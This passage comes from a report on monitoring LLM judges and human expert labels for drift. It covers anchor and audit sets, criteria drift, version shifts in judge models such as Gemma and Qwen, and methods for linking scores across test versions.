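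Anchors can also exaggerate a change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new version of Gemma was stricter than the old one by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors, but by only 0.11 on a wider pool, a difference that could be due to chance.

Anchors also become unreliable if they leak into the judge's training data or its prompt. If the judge's agreement with the experts rises on the anchors but not on a fresh random sample, the anchors may have leaked. Leakage is hard to prevent completely with a hosted judge, because every scoring run sends the anchors to the provider.

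Labels also become outdated when the policy changes. At each refresh, the company can add a group of anchors from new topics, with current labels and their own baseline, and keep scoring the old group too.

### A simpler audit set

A company that changes its judge only at planned times may not need continuous monitoring. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a routine for business researchers who use models to label text. It recommends 30 to 50 audit items for yes/no labels and 50 to 100 for more complex ones, with 100 as the default. About 60% should be clear cases, 30% borderline and 10% unusual. Researchers freeze the set, store a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later edit, and rerun the set whenever the model, its version or its settings change.

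They also set the decision rule in advance. A change in kappa of less than 0.05 passes, a change of at least 0.05 but less than 0.10 calls for an investigation, and a change of 0.10 or more requires going back to the old judge or finding the fault.

Deciding in advance is sensible, but these thresholds are too tight for such small sets. When the experts' labels are split evenly between two values, one reply in a set of 50 changes kappa by 0.04. Suppose a new judge differs from the old one on 10% of replies but is right as often overall. With 100 audit items, chance alone would change kappa by at least 0.05 about 43% of the time and by at least 0.10 about 15% of the time. With 400 items, these probabilities drop to 13% and 0.2%.

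Smaller sets can work when the judge gives detailed scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of five shifts between judges. One upgrade within a model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale.

### How the experts' standard moves

Anchors and audit sets both assume that "unacceptable" still means what it meant when the experts labelled them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people's criteria can change while they are grading. They watched nine practitioners assess a model that picked out named entities from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them had planned to fail any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later required only that most entries be proper nouns. One gave bad grades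 to outputs they did not think were bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Their sessions lasted about an hour, and the participants were still working out what they wanted, so the study provides little evidence about how fast an established policy changes. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes and raises the question of whether people were revising their criteria or just reacting to the outputs in front of them.

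For the company, the finding means new items can change the experts' standard. After reading the first dangerous reply about medication, an expert may adopt a rule that would also have rejected replies from last quarter. Netflix's weekly reviews repeatedly turned up failures that required new rules, and Kong and colleagues note that these can leave the agreement figures unchanged.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas from 0 to 10, and then to rate a second batch, typically about three weeks later. Both batches included the same human-written idea, but participants weren't told it would be repeated. The average score for that idea rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance (95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01). Individual ratings were much less stable, and one person's rating would have to change by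 more than 4.4 points before the change could confidently be attributed to a real change of opinion. The weight people gave to criteria such as originality and clarity did not change detectably.

Between the two batches, the team tuned its idea-selection system to the first ratings. The AI-written ideas it then selected scored 0.29 points higher than the first ones. But the unchanged idea had gained 0.44 points, so the corrected change was −0.16. The team concludes that drift in human standards explained the apparent gain. But the interval for the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the data do not rule out a modest real improvement.

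One labelling project shows how much ordinary inconsistency to expect. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) asked two annotators whether turns of phrase in research papers were annoying, and included 80 hidden repeats. One annotator gave 61 of the repeats the same label as before, and the other did so for 67. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels also rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches of recent papers labelled on different days, but stayed flat within each batch.

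*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a set of Setswana tweets, annotators' kappa was 0.98 on tweets they labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. People who label the same tweet in the same minute may be working side by side, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's standard changed.

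The company can do the same by hiding 50 old replies among the 500 that its experts label each quarter. A few changed labels in both directions are normal. If most changes go in one direction for several quarters, the experts' standard is moving.

### What to do about each cause

| Cause | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The new judge does worse on old replies with their old labels | Go back to the old judge, or measure the new one's errors and correct the published average |
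| Items | The old judge also does worse on new replies, and the experts' standard has not moved | Remove rewrites that make no sense, but keep sound replies that are harder |
| Judge and items together | The new judge loses more on new replies than on old ones | Find the topics responsible and have experts label them until the judge improves |
| Experts' standard | Relabelling changes old labels mostly in one direction | Decide which standard is right, then retrain the experts or relabel the anchors |

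When the judge is the cause, the right response depends on how its scores have changed. Zhang and Yang distinguish three cases:

- The level moves but the order of the items stays much the same. Qwen 3.6 scored proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5. Here they recommend recalibrating the scores.
- The order changes. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction would suit both. They recommend rescoring the old items with the new judge, or keeping the old judge.
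- The judge stops distinguishing between items. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, and they recommend not using such a judge at all. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read only those would not have noticed.

They estimate that about 200 judge calls on anchors are enough to tell these cases apart. They set their thresholds after collecting most of the data, although the diagnoses for two later pairs of models were plausible. The rule may also be stricter than they suggest. In all three pairs, the order changed more between versions than between repeat runs of either version, so the rule would require rescoring even for the Qwen upgrade. For that upgrade, recalibration could correct the average but explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed.

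When the experts' standard has changed on purpose, the company has to change the judge's instructions too, and then check that the judge's labels change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the grading criteria for 1,000 medical conversations. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it reversed in only 16.8% of the Gemma cases and 32.2% of the Llama cases. Another model had written the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain such low figures. Relabelled anchors are a good test of whether the judge applies the new standard, especially those whose correct label has changed under the new policy.

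### Comparing scores across versions

A filter that scored 88% on last quarter's test set and 84% on this quarter's may not have got worse. Running the same filter on both versions is the simplest way to find out. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends testing the same few systems under the old and new set-ups whenever continuity matters. Without this overlap, it advises treating the two versions as separate comparisons.

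Testing one system on both versions is not enough to convert old scores into new ones, because the gap between versions may depend on how good the system is. Suppose a weak filter scores 70% on the old version and 60% on the new one, while a strong filter scores 90% and 88%. The gap is 10 points for the weak filter and 2 for the strong one, so subtracting the same number of points from every old score would not work. A straight line through the two results would convert an old score of 80% into 74%, but the company would need to test more filters to know whether a line fits.

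One example comes from METR, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared seven systems that METR had tested on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its measure. If one system could handle tasks twice as long as another could on version 1.0, it could handle tasks about 2.3 times as long on version 1.1. With only seven systems, the evidence that the ratio changed is thin (the 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39, where 1 means no change). The paper recommends choosing the systems or items shared by both versions in advance, so that they cover the whole range of scores.

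This is easier with AI systems than with people. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that a model does not get tired or improve with practice, so every model can answer every item and link one version to another. The company can therefore store several old filters and run them all on each new version.

For at least one quarter, it should also have both judges label both sets of replies and publish the two results side by side. Error accumulates when each version is linked only to the one before it. If each link has a standard error of 1.5 points and the errors are independent, the link between the first version and the ninth has a standard error of about 4.2 points. Running today's filters on the original private set gives a direct comparison, as long as that set's labels still match the policy.
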